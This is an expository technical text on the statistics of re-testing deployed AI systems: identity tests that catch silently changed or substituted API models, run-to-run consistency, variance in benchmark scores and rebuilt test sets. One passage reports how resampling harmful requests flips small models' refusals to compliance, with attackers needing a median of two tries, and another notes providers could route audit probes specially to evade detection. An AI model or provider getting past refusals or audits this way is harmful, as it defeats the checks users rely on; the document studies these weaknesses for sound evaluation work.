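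### Identity tests

Gao and colleagues framed the problem as a comparison of two samples, one from an endpoint (an address at which a provider serves a model) and one from a reference. Their null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in a chosen set, replies from both follow the same distribution. The reference can be the published weights, which the tester runs, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. A re-test of a closed model usually needs a sample from the earlier endpoint, so the evaluator has to collect it at the time of the first test.

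Their preferred measure gives two replies to the same prompt one point for each position at which they have the same token. The distance between the samples is then

D = average score within the reference sample + average score within the new sample − 2 × average score between the samples

If nothing has changed, replies from different samples are as alike as replies from the same sample, so D is close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled D is at least as large as the real one.

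In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a 5% false-alarm rate and a median power of 77% against quantised and watermarked versions of a model (a watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights. Some differed a lot; Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, for example, was about as far from them as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

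*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. The tester sends the endpoint 100 ordinary user prompts and generates 100 replies to each on a trusted local copy of the model. Each reply is scored by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy. If the endpoint and the local copy behave identically, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to take any rank among the local replies to the same prompt. The test checks whether the ranks from all the prompts are evenly spread.

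Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of requests, from none to all, that a provider might divert to a substitute. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, and at least 0.86 for hidden instructions that remove safety limits. It was only 0.05 for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, no better than the false-alarm rate.

Log-probability tracking uses more information per request. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the chosen token. On each occasion, the tester repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. The null hypothesis is that the log probabilities follow the same distribution on both occasions. The statistic is the absolute difference between each token's mean log probability on the two occasions, averaged over tokens. The p-value again comes from shuffling.

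Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how well tests detect small changes to a model. It makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), adding noise to its weights or removing some of them. They report the AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would give 0.5. Across 290 variants of five models, log-probability tracking reached 0.92, a 100-question algebra test 0.88 and model equality testing 0.67. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, but a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14 for tracking and $332 for the algebra test.

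Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If that rate held steady, an endpoint would have about a one in three chance of changing within six months. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero on 19 OpenAI endpoints. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

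Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the others, the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues offers a text-only test based on "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are practically tied at temperature zero. Even a small change in the weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token every time. The null hypothesis is that the set of tied tokens has not changed. The method had an AUC of 0.90 on TinyChange. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 live endpoints, including the Together AI redirection.

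*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The researchers ask five simple questions 50 times each, such as picking a number or a colour from a list, because models have characteristic preferences in such choices. The null hypothesis is that the relay and a trusted endpoint have the same answer probabilities on all five questions. A chi-squared test compares the answer counts for each question, and a combined p-value gives most weight to the questions with the strongest evidence of a difference.

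For each of four claimed models, the relay served the claimed model and 15 substitutes in turn. The audit gave the right verdict in more than 99.5% of cases. This average mostly reflects the audit's power to detect substitutes, since the relay served the claimed model in only one case in 16. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%.

The methods also differ in what they require of the tester:

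| Method | Requests to the endpoint per check | What else the tester needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 250 | Reference weights or stored replies | Less than $1 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | A local copy of the model, generating 10,000 replies | Not stated in dollars |
| Log-probability tracking | 10, each for one token | An endpoint that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
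| Border inputs | 15, each for one token | 50 stored replies per prompt | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Relay audit | 250 | 5,000 stored replies from a trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

### Keeping serving noise out of the verdict

These tests allow for serving noise by comparing distributions instead of single replies. Both samples contain the noise, so the shuffled comparisons do too. This works only if the samples are exchangeable when the instance has not changed. An evaluator who collects the reference sample at night and the new sample at midday may detect the difference in server load rather than a change in the instance. It is safer to spread both collections over several days and times of day.

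To test the effect of hardware alone, Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of processor. Their test rejected the null hypothesis 6% to 9% of the time, close to its nominal 5%. Formatting can have a larger effect. Model equality testing rejected one Mistral endpoint every time because its replies lacked a leading space. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

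A tester can also include acceptable variation in the null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues did not want to flag providers for storing weights at 16 bits instead of 32, which is common practice, so they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions. This approach loses some statistical power.

Frequent monitoring needs a stricter threshold, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms in a year of hourly checks. In their live log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. With border inputs, they required the new behaviour to last at least four days. These rules prevent false alarms but miss small or brief changes.

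### One dated endpoint, two opposite results

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) ran the same protocol eight times in May and eight times in June, and got opposite results. In the protocol, an AI agent answers tasks using one of 11 prompting strategies. GPT-4o judges whether each answer beats a baseline answer, and winning strategies become more likely to be used. Liu trains one agent on text tasks and then on visual tasks, and compares its final mix of strategies with that of an agent trained only on visual tasks. The *coupling coefficient* is the distance between the two mixes divided by the size of the visual-only mix. Zero means the text training made no difference to the final mix.

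In May 2026 the eight runs had a mean coupling of 1.176, with every run between 0.74 and 1.74. In June all eight runs had a coupling of zero. Both batches used the endpoint name gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which refers to a dated snapshot. Randomly dividing the 16 results into two groups of eight would separate them this cleanly about once in 6,000 tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the measured shift.

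The evidence does not support Liu's claim that a silent model update by OpenAI is the only plausible explanation. Both batches reached GPT-4o through a proxy, api2d, which could have started sending requests elsewhere. On 27 June Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot name through another service, DMXAPI, and again found strong coupling in all ten runs. A lasting update by OpenAI should have affected these runs too. The paper describes a DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API, but states in its limitations that nobody attempted one.

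The zeros are also suspicious because the agent picks strategies at random, so two separately trained agents should almost never end up with identical mixes. They would if the strategy weights never changed, for example because the program could not read GPT-4o's verdicts. That would be a fault in the test, and the model might not have changed.

The evaluator cannot distinguish between these explanations from eight runs per month, because all the runs in a batch shared the same proxy and program. An inexpensive identity test alongside each batch would have helped. Chauvin and colleagues tracked this snapshot on OpenAI's service from June to December 2025 and found no change, but nobody has reported similar tracking for May and June 2026. Without such evidence, the evaluator cannot show that the instance stayed the same, so the June batch is not a fair repeat-run re-test.

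### Equal weights or equal behaviour

Two endpoints can be the same because they have identical weights or because they behave the same way on the probes, the prompts that an identity test sends. The tests above measure behaviour. Miao and colleagues state that their audit assesses behaviour and does not verify weights.

A fair re-test requires the same configuration as well as the same weights. Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed its configuration in 26 ways. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, the audit flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. These flags are false alarms if the goal is to catch model substitution, but correct detections for a re-test, because an instance includes its instructions. However, some larger changes to both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash went undetected in all 100 audits.

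The weights don't have to be exactly equal either. The predictive distribution for a re-test assumes that the system's chances of failing on the relevant inputs have stayed the same, and a system whose weights have been rounded to 16 bits could still meet that condition. Equal behaviour on the relevant inputs is therefore the better standard, and matching weights are strong evidence of it if the rest of the set-up also matches.

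The probes are seldom the relevant inputs, but they can still be informative because many changes to a model have wide effects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia passages. A narrow change may go undetected. If the billing company adds a filter that blocks some refund questions, the reply to "x" will probably stay the same. A test of the bare model will also miss changes in the documents that the assistant retrieves. The evaluator should therefore send probes through the whole assistant where possible and include some billing questions.

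A pass is stronger evidence that the model is unchanged when the test has more power. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the provider has quantised the model. After a pass on a test with 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, that chance falls to about 6%. If the power is only 5%, as it is for some 8-bit versions, the chance stays at 20%.

Some differences can't be detected with a given statistic, no matter how many replies the tester collects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance can be zero for two different distributions, because it compares replies one position at a time. For example, one assistant might answer "refund approved" half the time and "charge denied" the other half, while another answers "refund denied" and "charge approved" equally often. The two assistants use each word in each position at the same rate, so the distance is zero, even though their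 decisions are reversed.

A pass also does not rule out faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, an audit of 250 randomly chosen requests would have included only two misrouted ones on average, and none about one time in seven. A provider that wants to avoid detection could recognise the probes and send only those to the original model. A pass applies only to the period in which the tester collected the replies, so the evaluator should run the identity test during the re-test.

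If an identity test fails, the evaluator is no longer justified in judging the new score by the old instance's predictive distribution. The evaluator can still report the new score, but as the first result for a changed system. A failed test does not show that the system got worse. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints and found that the distance between their outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed.

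## Running the same inputs again on the same instance

When the same inputs are run again on an unchanged instance, only random sampling, serving noise or an inconsistent scorer can change the score. How much it should change depends on how the failures are spread across the inputs, which the pass rate alone doesn't show.

### Two assistants with the same pass rate

A single run of a test can't show whether an AI system's failures are consistent or random. For example, two billing assistants might each pass 90% of a set of questions, but one always fails the same 10%, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any question on any run.

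Their users face different risks. Suppose each customer asks the same question every month for a year. With the predictable assistant, nine customers in ten never see a failure, and the tenth gets a bad answer all twelve times. With the erratic assistant, 72% of customers see at least one failure, but only about 3% see more than three. Asking again helps only with the erratic assistant, and only if the customer notices the answer is wrong.

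The predictable assistant is easier to manage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that developers can debug failures that occur on a fixed set of tasks and put guardrails around them. The billing company could send the questions its assistant fails on to its staff, but until somebody finds the pattern, a small group of customers experiences all the failures.

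### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with *outcome consistency*. The evaluator runs each task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that pass. Then

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always passes or always fails contributes 1. A task with p = 0.9 contributes 0.8² = 0.64, and one with p = 0.5 contributes 0. A pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives the formula, (2p − 1)². An assistant that fails every task every time has a perfect C, so the measure is only useful alongside the pass rate.

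Outcome consistency (C) also gives the pass mark for a repeat-run re-test. If both tests ask the same n questions once each, and the runs are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √((1 − C)/(2n)).

Another measure, pass^k (read "pass to the k"), is the chance of succeeding on all k tries. For one task it equals p^k, so a task with p = 0.9 has a 66% chance of passing four times in a row (0.9⁴) and a 43% chance of passing eight times. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a whole test, the evaluator calculates either measure for each task and averages the results. Applying the formula to the overall pass rate instead would give the predictable assistant a pass^4 of 66%, when the correct figure is 90%.

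The table compares the two assistants with the original billing assistant, which passes 20 of its 200 questions half the time and gets the same result on every run for each of the other 180.

| | Pass rate | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency | Largest fall within two standard errors, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable assistant | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Original billing assistant | 90% | 94.4% | 85.6% | 0.90 | 3.2 points |
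| Erratic assistant | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 0.64 | 6.0 points |

A four-point drop would therefore be normal for the erratic assistant but suspicious for the original one. For the predictable assistant, even one new failure would mean that something had changed.

To set the pass mark this way, the evaluator needs several runs per question in the first test. With only one run, the measured p is always 0 or 1, so every question looks perfectly consistent. With a few runs, C is still too high on average. For example, a question with a true p of 0.5 has an average C of 0.2 over five runs instead of 0. Multiplying 1 − C by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs per question, removes this bias.

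### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed that setting.

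Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and pass@k was well above pass^k. Newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order.

These results probably overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use, where the temperature is often above zero. The formula also has the upward bias described above. The GAIA results could also err in the other direction, because the agents browse the live web and some of the variation between runs could come from differences in the pages they find. This is a reason to freeze an agent's environment before a repeat-run re-test.

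### Refusals that flip

Inconsistency matters more when the task is to refuse a dangerous request, because the person asking can try again. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) measured how often repeating a request changes the outcome. The study gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. (A sampling seed fixes the random choices made while generating an answer, and is unrelated to the training seed.) Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

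Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. This range is higher than a repeat-run re-test would produce, because changing the temperature changes the instance. With the temperature fixed, 5% to 12% of requests changed labels across the five seeds at a temperature of 0, and 13% to 24% did at a temperature of 1.

Some of these flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, had 81 requests with mixed labels, and for nine of them all five answers were identical, so only the judge had varied. The true number of judge errors may be higher, since this check can't detect them when the answers differ. The flip rate also depends on the use of three labels. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of requests flipped, but this falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe and 11.4% if it counts as safe.

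The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. In an exploratory analysis, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. The average flip rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests in the test.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. The median was two among the 454 model-request pairs that produced at least one fully compliant answer. These pairs make up 13% of the total, and the other pairs produced no such answer in 20 tries. The models are small by current standards, and it is unclear from the study whether larger ones flip as often.

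The share of requests that flip depends on the number of runs. A request with a 2% chance of compliance per run will get mixed labels about 10% of the time in five runs and 33% of the time in 20. Flip rates are therefore comparable only if the number of runs is the same.

A few clean runs are also weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. If a model complies with a request 63% of the time, it will still refuse in all three of three runs about one time in twenty. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that many combinations of model and prompt had no failures in up to three runs, and that running prompts more times changed how the models ranked on safety. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that every model it compared scored well on a shallow test but failed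 some of the time under repeated sampling.

### Variation within one model

Scores on a scale vary between runs too. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request ten ways, and each model answered each wording 100 times at its provider's default settings. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer.

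| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The remaining variance comes from some wordings suiting some models better than others.

An evaluator who re-tests one model should exclude the variance between models. Repeated runs then account for about 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas. One measure of a model's output can therefore be fairly stable while another is mostly noise, so each needs its own pass mark. These percentages come from a single creative task, where variety is desirable, and do not apply to factual questions.

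### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) is a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The main score, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total.

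The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored 18.6%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try.

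If Astra failed at random, with the same 97.8% chance of getting each question right, it would complete only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families. It completed 92.4%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the questions or families.

The family score also doesn't isolate randomness. A model that always failed the same 12 of the 544 questions and never failed the others would score 97.8% on a single try. If those 12 questions were in different families, it would complete 91% of families, close to Astra's result, with no variation between runs. Kelly and colleagues also define pass^4 for single questions, which is the measure that matches a repeat-run re-test.

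An original question qualified for the exam only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This made the exam harder than a random set of easy questions, so the scores don't measure failure rates for everyday questions.

### When the questions become familiar

The billing assistant could score 90% on its 200 questions every month and still fail most questions about a new tariff that none of the 200 mention.

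The set can also lose its value over time. An instance with fixed weights and no memory can't learn the questions between two tests, but its developers can tune the next version to them, and published questions can end up in training data. Even honestly choosing the version with the best score can inflate the result. Suppose a vendor tries 20 changes to the erratic assistant, none of which makes a real difference, and keeps the version that scores highest on the 200 questions. That version will score about 94% on average, although its true pass rate is still 90%.

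In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a way to consult the same held-out data many times, called the *reusable holdout*. The developer has a working set of questions, and a program guards a hidden set drawn from the same population. Each time the developer submits a version, the program compares its scores on the two sets:

1. If the scores are close, the program returns only the working-set score, so the developer learns very little about the hidden questions.
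2. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the program returns the hidden-set score with some random noise added. The threshold is also noisy.
3. After a fixed number of large gaps, the program stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of accurate answers the program can give grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few submissions produce a large gap. The guarantee applies to accuracy in the wider population of questions, and it requires a large hidden set. With only 200 questions, the noise would probably hide a four-point drop. The method also offers no protection if somebody leaks the questions.

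Sequestered test data, which developers never see, reduce the risk of a leak. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 432 of the exam's 544 questions are private and that models have no internet access while they answer. The much harder Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, which is meant to measure overfitting to the public questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025).

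If public and private questions are exchangeable, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably been tuned to them. Small gaps are hard to interpret. For a model with a 90% pass rate, the difference between scores on 112 public and 432 private questions has a standard error of at least 3.2 points, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Test questions are rarely kept completely private. An evaluator who tests a model through its provider's API sends the questions to the provider's servers, so a contract should forbid the provider from keeping them or training on them. Humanity's First Exam has a further weakness, because Google holds the private questions and also sells some of the models the exam ranks.

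### Reproducing an incident and confirming a repair

Some re-tests need the original inputs. Suppose a customer reports that the billing assistant promised a refund against company policy. To reproduce the incident, the evaluator restores the full input, including the earlier conversation and the documents the assistant retrieved, and runs it many times. If the failure occurs in 5% of runs, the evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a single run without the failure is almost no evidence against the customer's report.

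A repair changes the instance, so confirming that it worked takes a slightly different method. The evaluator uses the repeat-run scheme to predict the results if the repair had done nothing, then checks whether the new results are better than predicted. Suppose the refund question failed in 6 of 20 runs before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards. If the repair had no effect, all six failures would fall in the first 20 runs only about one time in a hundred. If there had been only one failure, it would fall in the first 20 runs half the time even with an ineffective repair, so 20 clean runs afterwards would prove little.

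Rerunning only the questions that failed makes a repair look better than it is. When the original billing assistant fails 20 of its 200 questions, about ten of the failures are on questions it passes half the time, so around five of the 20 will pass on the next run without any repair. Running each failed question many times before the repair avoids this mistake.

The evaluator should also rerun the questions that used to pass, in case the repair broke something else. A repair that works for one wording may not work for another, so it is worth adding a few close variants of the failed question and not showing them to the people making the repair.

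## Testing the same instance on new inputs

The billing assistant's manager needs to test it on new questions to learn how it will handle next month's customers. These may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the score can change even if the assistant does not. Part of this change is due to chance in which questions are picked, and an evaluator can calculate how large that part is likely to be. The rest depends on where the questions come from.

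### Two accuracies with different margins of error

The NIST guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) shows how to estimate both benchmark accuracy (on the test's own questions) and generalised accuracy (on all similar questions). The share of correct answers can serve as the estimate of both, but the confidence interval for generalised accuracy is wider because it also accounts for variation in which questions were chosen.

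The usual formula for the standard error of an average gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. NIST adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In that case, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the data can't show that it would do better on similar ones.

### Splitting the variance of a score

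A short derivation gives the size of the difference. Let p be the probability that the assistant passes a particular input on any one run. The evaluator runs the assistant K times on each of n inputs and averages all the results.

1. For a fixed input, the average over K independent runs has an expected value of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/K.
2. For an input drawn at random, p varies too. By the law of total variance, the variance of the average is now the variance of the expected values plus the average of the variances. That makes V_in + V_out/K, where the input variance V_in is the variance of p across inputs, and the output variance V_out is the average of p(1 − p).
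3. Averaging over n independently drawn inputs divides the result by n.

So the variance that each test contributes to the difference between two scores is

new inputs: (V_in + V_out/K)/n

repeated inputs: V_out/(nK)

The second line has no V_in term because both tests use the same inputs, so differences in difficulty cancel. V_out equals (1 − C)/4, where C is the outcome consistency from the previous section.

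Suppose an assistant has an input variance of 0.15 and an output variance of 0.05, and each test uses 100 inputs with five runs per input. (For pass-or-fail scores, the two variances add up to m(1 − m), where m is the overall pass rate, so this assistant passes about 72% of the time.) If two tests use the same inputs, each contributes 0.05/500 = 0.0001 to the variance of the difference between their scores. That variance is 0.0002, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the second test uses new inputs, each test contributes (0.15 + 0.05/5)/100 = 0.0016, and the standard deviation of the difference is 5.7 points.

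An unchanged assistant would therefore drop by at least four points in about one in 400 re-tests on the same inputs, but in about one in four re-tests on new inputs.

The same formulas show what more data would achieve:

| Size of each test | Standard deviation of the difference, repeated inputs | Standard deviation of the difference, new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, 1 run each | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
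| 100 inputs, 5 runs each | 1.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 inputs, 50 runs each | 0.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 500 inputs, 1 run each | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |

When a re-test uses new inputs, running 500 inputs once each is twice as precise as running 100 inputs five times each. The first test also limits how precise the comparison can be. If it used 100 inputs with five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between the two results can't fall below 4.0 points, however many new inputs the re-test uses.

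### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating these components with a *generalised linear mixed model*. In a simple version,

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the AI system − difficulty of the question

and the difficulties are draws from a normal distribution. Fitting the model to all the answers gives an estimate of each system's ability, each question's difficulty and the spread of difficulties.

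They tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave the widest intervals for generalised accuracy. Using several runs per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The mixed model's extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, although the model gives evaluators some ways to check those assumptions.

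The split between run-to-run and question-to-question variance can differ between tests with the same average score. The models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table task, but their performance varied more between questions. A re-test that repeats the same questions therefore needs a tighter pass mark on the table task than on the logic task. For new questions with one run each, the pass marks should be nearly the same, because the two variance components add up to about 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14 on both tasks.

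### How much repeated runs can gain

In the example above, running 100 inputs five times each gives a score with a standard error of 4.0 points for new inputs and 1.0 point for the fixed set. Treating the 500 results as independent observations would give √(0.20/500), or 2.0 points, which is half the correct figure for new inputs and twice the correct figure for the fixed set.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found almost exactly this on real data. The researchers gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, with five runs for each of two prompt wordings, and LeetCode's own judge marked every program. For the median model, the interval from pooled runs was 2.05 times too narrow for generalising to new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 59.6% of problems with the more detailed prompt.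 Its 95% interval was 8.6 points wide with pooled runs, 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set.

Runs on the same problem tend to agree. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems, so the later runs added little information. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ = V_in/(V_in + V_out), measures this agreement. Pooling K runs per problem therefore makes the interval for new inputs too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ). The median ρ was 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.0 for five runs.

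With the correct intervals, the data could not show which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, including GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. A buyer who picks the higher-ranked of two adjacent models on such a test may be choosing one that ranked higher only by chance.

Compared with a single run, even unlimited runs can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + V_out/V_in, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at best.

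More problems are better than more runs, but a new problem costs more than another answer to an old one, because somebody has to write it and check the solution. The most efficient number of runs is

K = √((V_out/V_in) × (cost of a new input / cost of a run))

If the variance is 0.05 between runs on the same input and 0.15 between inputs, five runs per input are best when a new input costs 75 times as much as a run. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the two variances with a pilot of two or three runs per input, since one run per input can't separate them. After that, most of the budget should go to new inputs.

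These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably raise the output variance. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems available instead of a random sample, so the interval for "new problems" assumes that future problems will resemble those of early 2026. The advice to count problems instead of runs applies more widely. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for instance, uses 50 runs for each competition problem but treats the problems as the units in its significance tests.

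### Comparing two systems on the same questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Wang used millions of answers to individual questions to measure how much the difference between two models' scores varies when both answer the same questions. Output noise was usually larger than input noise, so averaging over repeated runs helped a great deal.

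HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, a comparison that ignores that both answered the same questions needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach the conventional 5% significance level. A *paired comparison*, which takes the difference on each question before averaging, needs 8 points. Also averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

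The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues analysed single scores and Wang analysed differences. Models tend to struggle with the same questions, and pairing cancels the difficulty they share. Suppose two assistants each have an input variance of 0.15 and an output variance of 0.05, and their pass probabilities have a covariance of 0.13 across questions. The input variance of the difference is

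0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.04

The output variance of the difference is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, because chance affects the two assistants' answers independently. With one run per question, inputs account for 75% of the variance of each assistant's score but only 29% of the variance of the difference between their scores.

Temperature also affects which kind of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that input noise contributed more to the paired differences at a temperature of 0.2, while output noise contributed more at 0.8. Zhou and colleagues worked at temperatures near 0.2.

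Pairing can make a new-input re-test much more sensitive. If the evaluator can still run a copy of the spring instance, the best approach is to give the new questions to both the copy and the system now in service. If the two are the same instance, the difference between their scores has the standard deviation of a repeat-run re-test, which in the example is 1.4 points instead of 5.7 without pairing.

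If no copy exists, the evaluator can use another fixed system as a reference, such as a stored open model. The evaluator gives it both sets of questions and subtracts its change in score from the assistant's. With the variances and covariance above and five runs per question, the standard deviation falls from 5.7 to 3.5 points. The subtraction also removes any difference in difficulty that affects both systems equally, which larger samples can't do.

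### Rebuilt test sets as natural experiments

So far the arithmetic has assumed that both sets of questions come from the same population. Researchers have tested how hard this is to achieve by rebuilding well-known benchmarks and giving the new versions to existing models. The models stay the same, so a fall in the score must come from the questions. It has three possible parts:

old score − new score = inflation of the old score + difference in difficulty + chance

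Inflation arises when developers have tuned their models to the old questions or trained on them.

#### Images

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about a decade. They followed the original procedures closely, even restricting the new ImageNet photographs to those uploaded in a similar period. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, which kept the sampling error to about one point, too little to explain the fall.

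Each point of improvement on the old test set went with 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the lower scores on the new ones, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they could not rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

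Recht and colleagues also showed how much the selection rule affects accuracy. They built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images, using each image's *selection frequency*, the share of annotators who said it showed the object in its label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original's selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on the set drawn from images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher on the set of images with the highest frequencies.

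Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching itself had made the new set harder. Only about ten annotators had rated each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Unlike the new candidates, the original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter. When a candidate and an original image had the same measured frequency, the candidate's was therefore more likely to be too high by chance.

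Engstrom and colleagues compare this to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and look rigged. On the next flip, about half of those will land tails. When they had 40 annotators rate each image again, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

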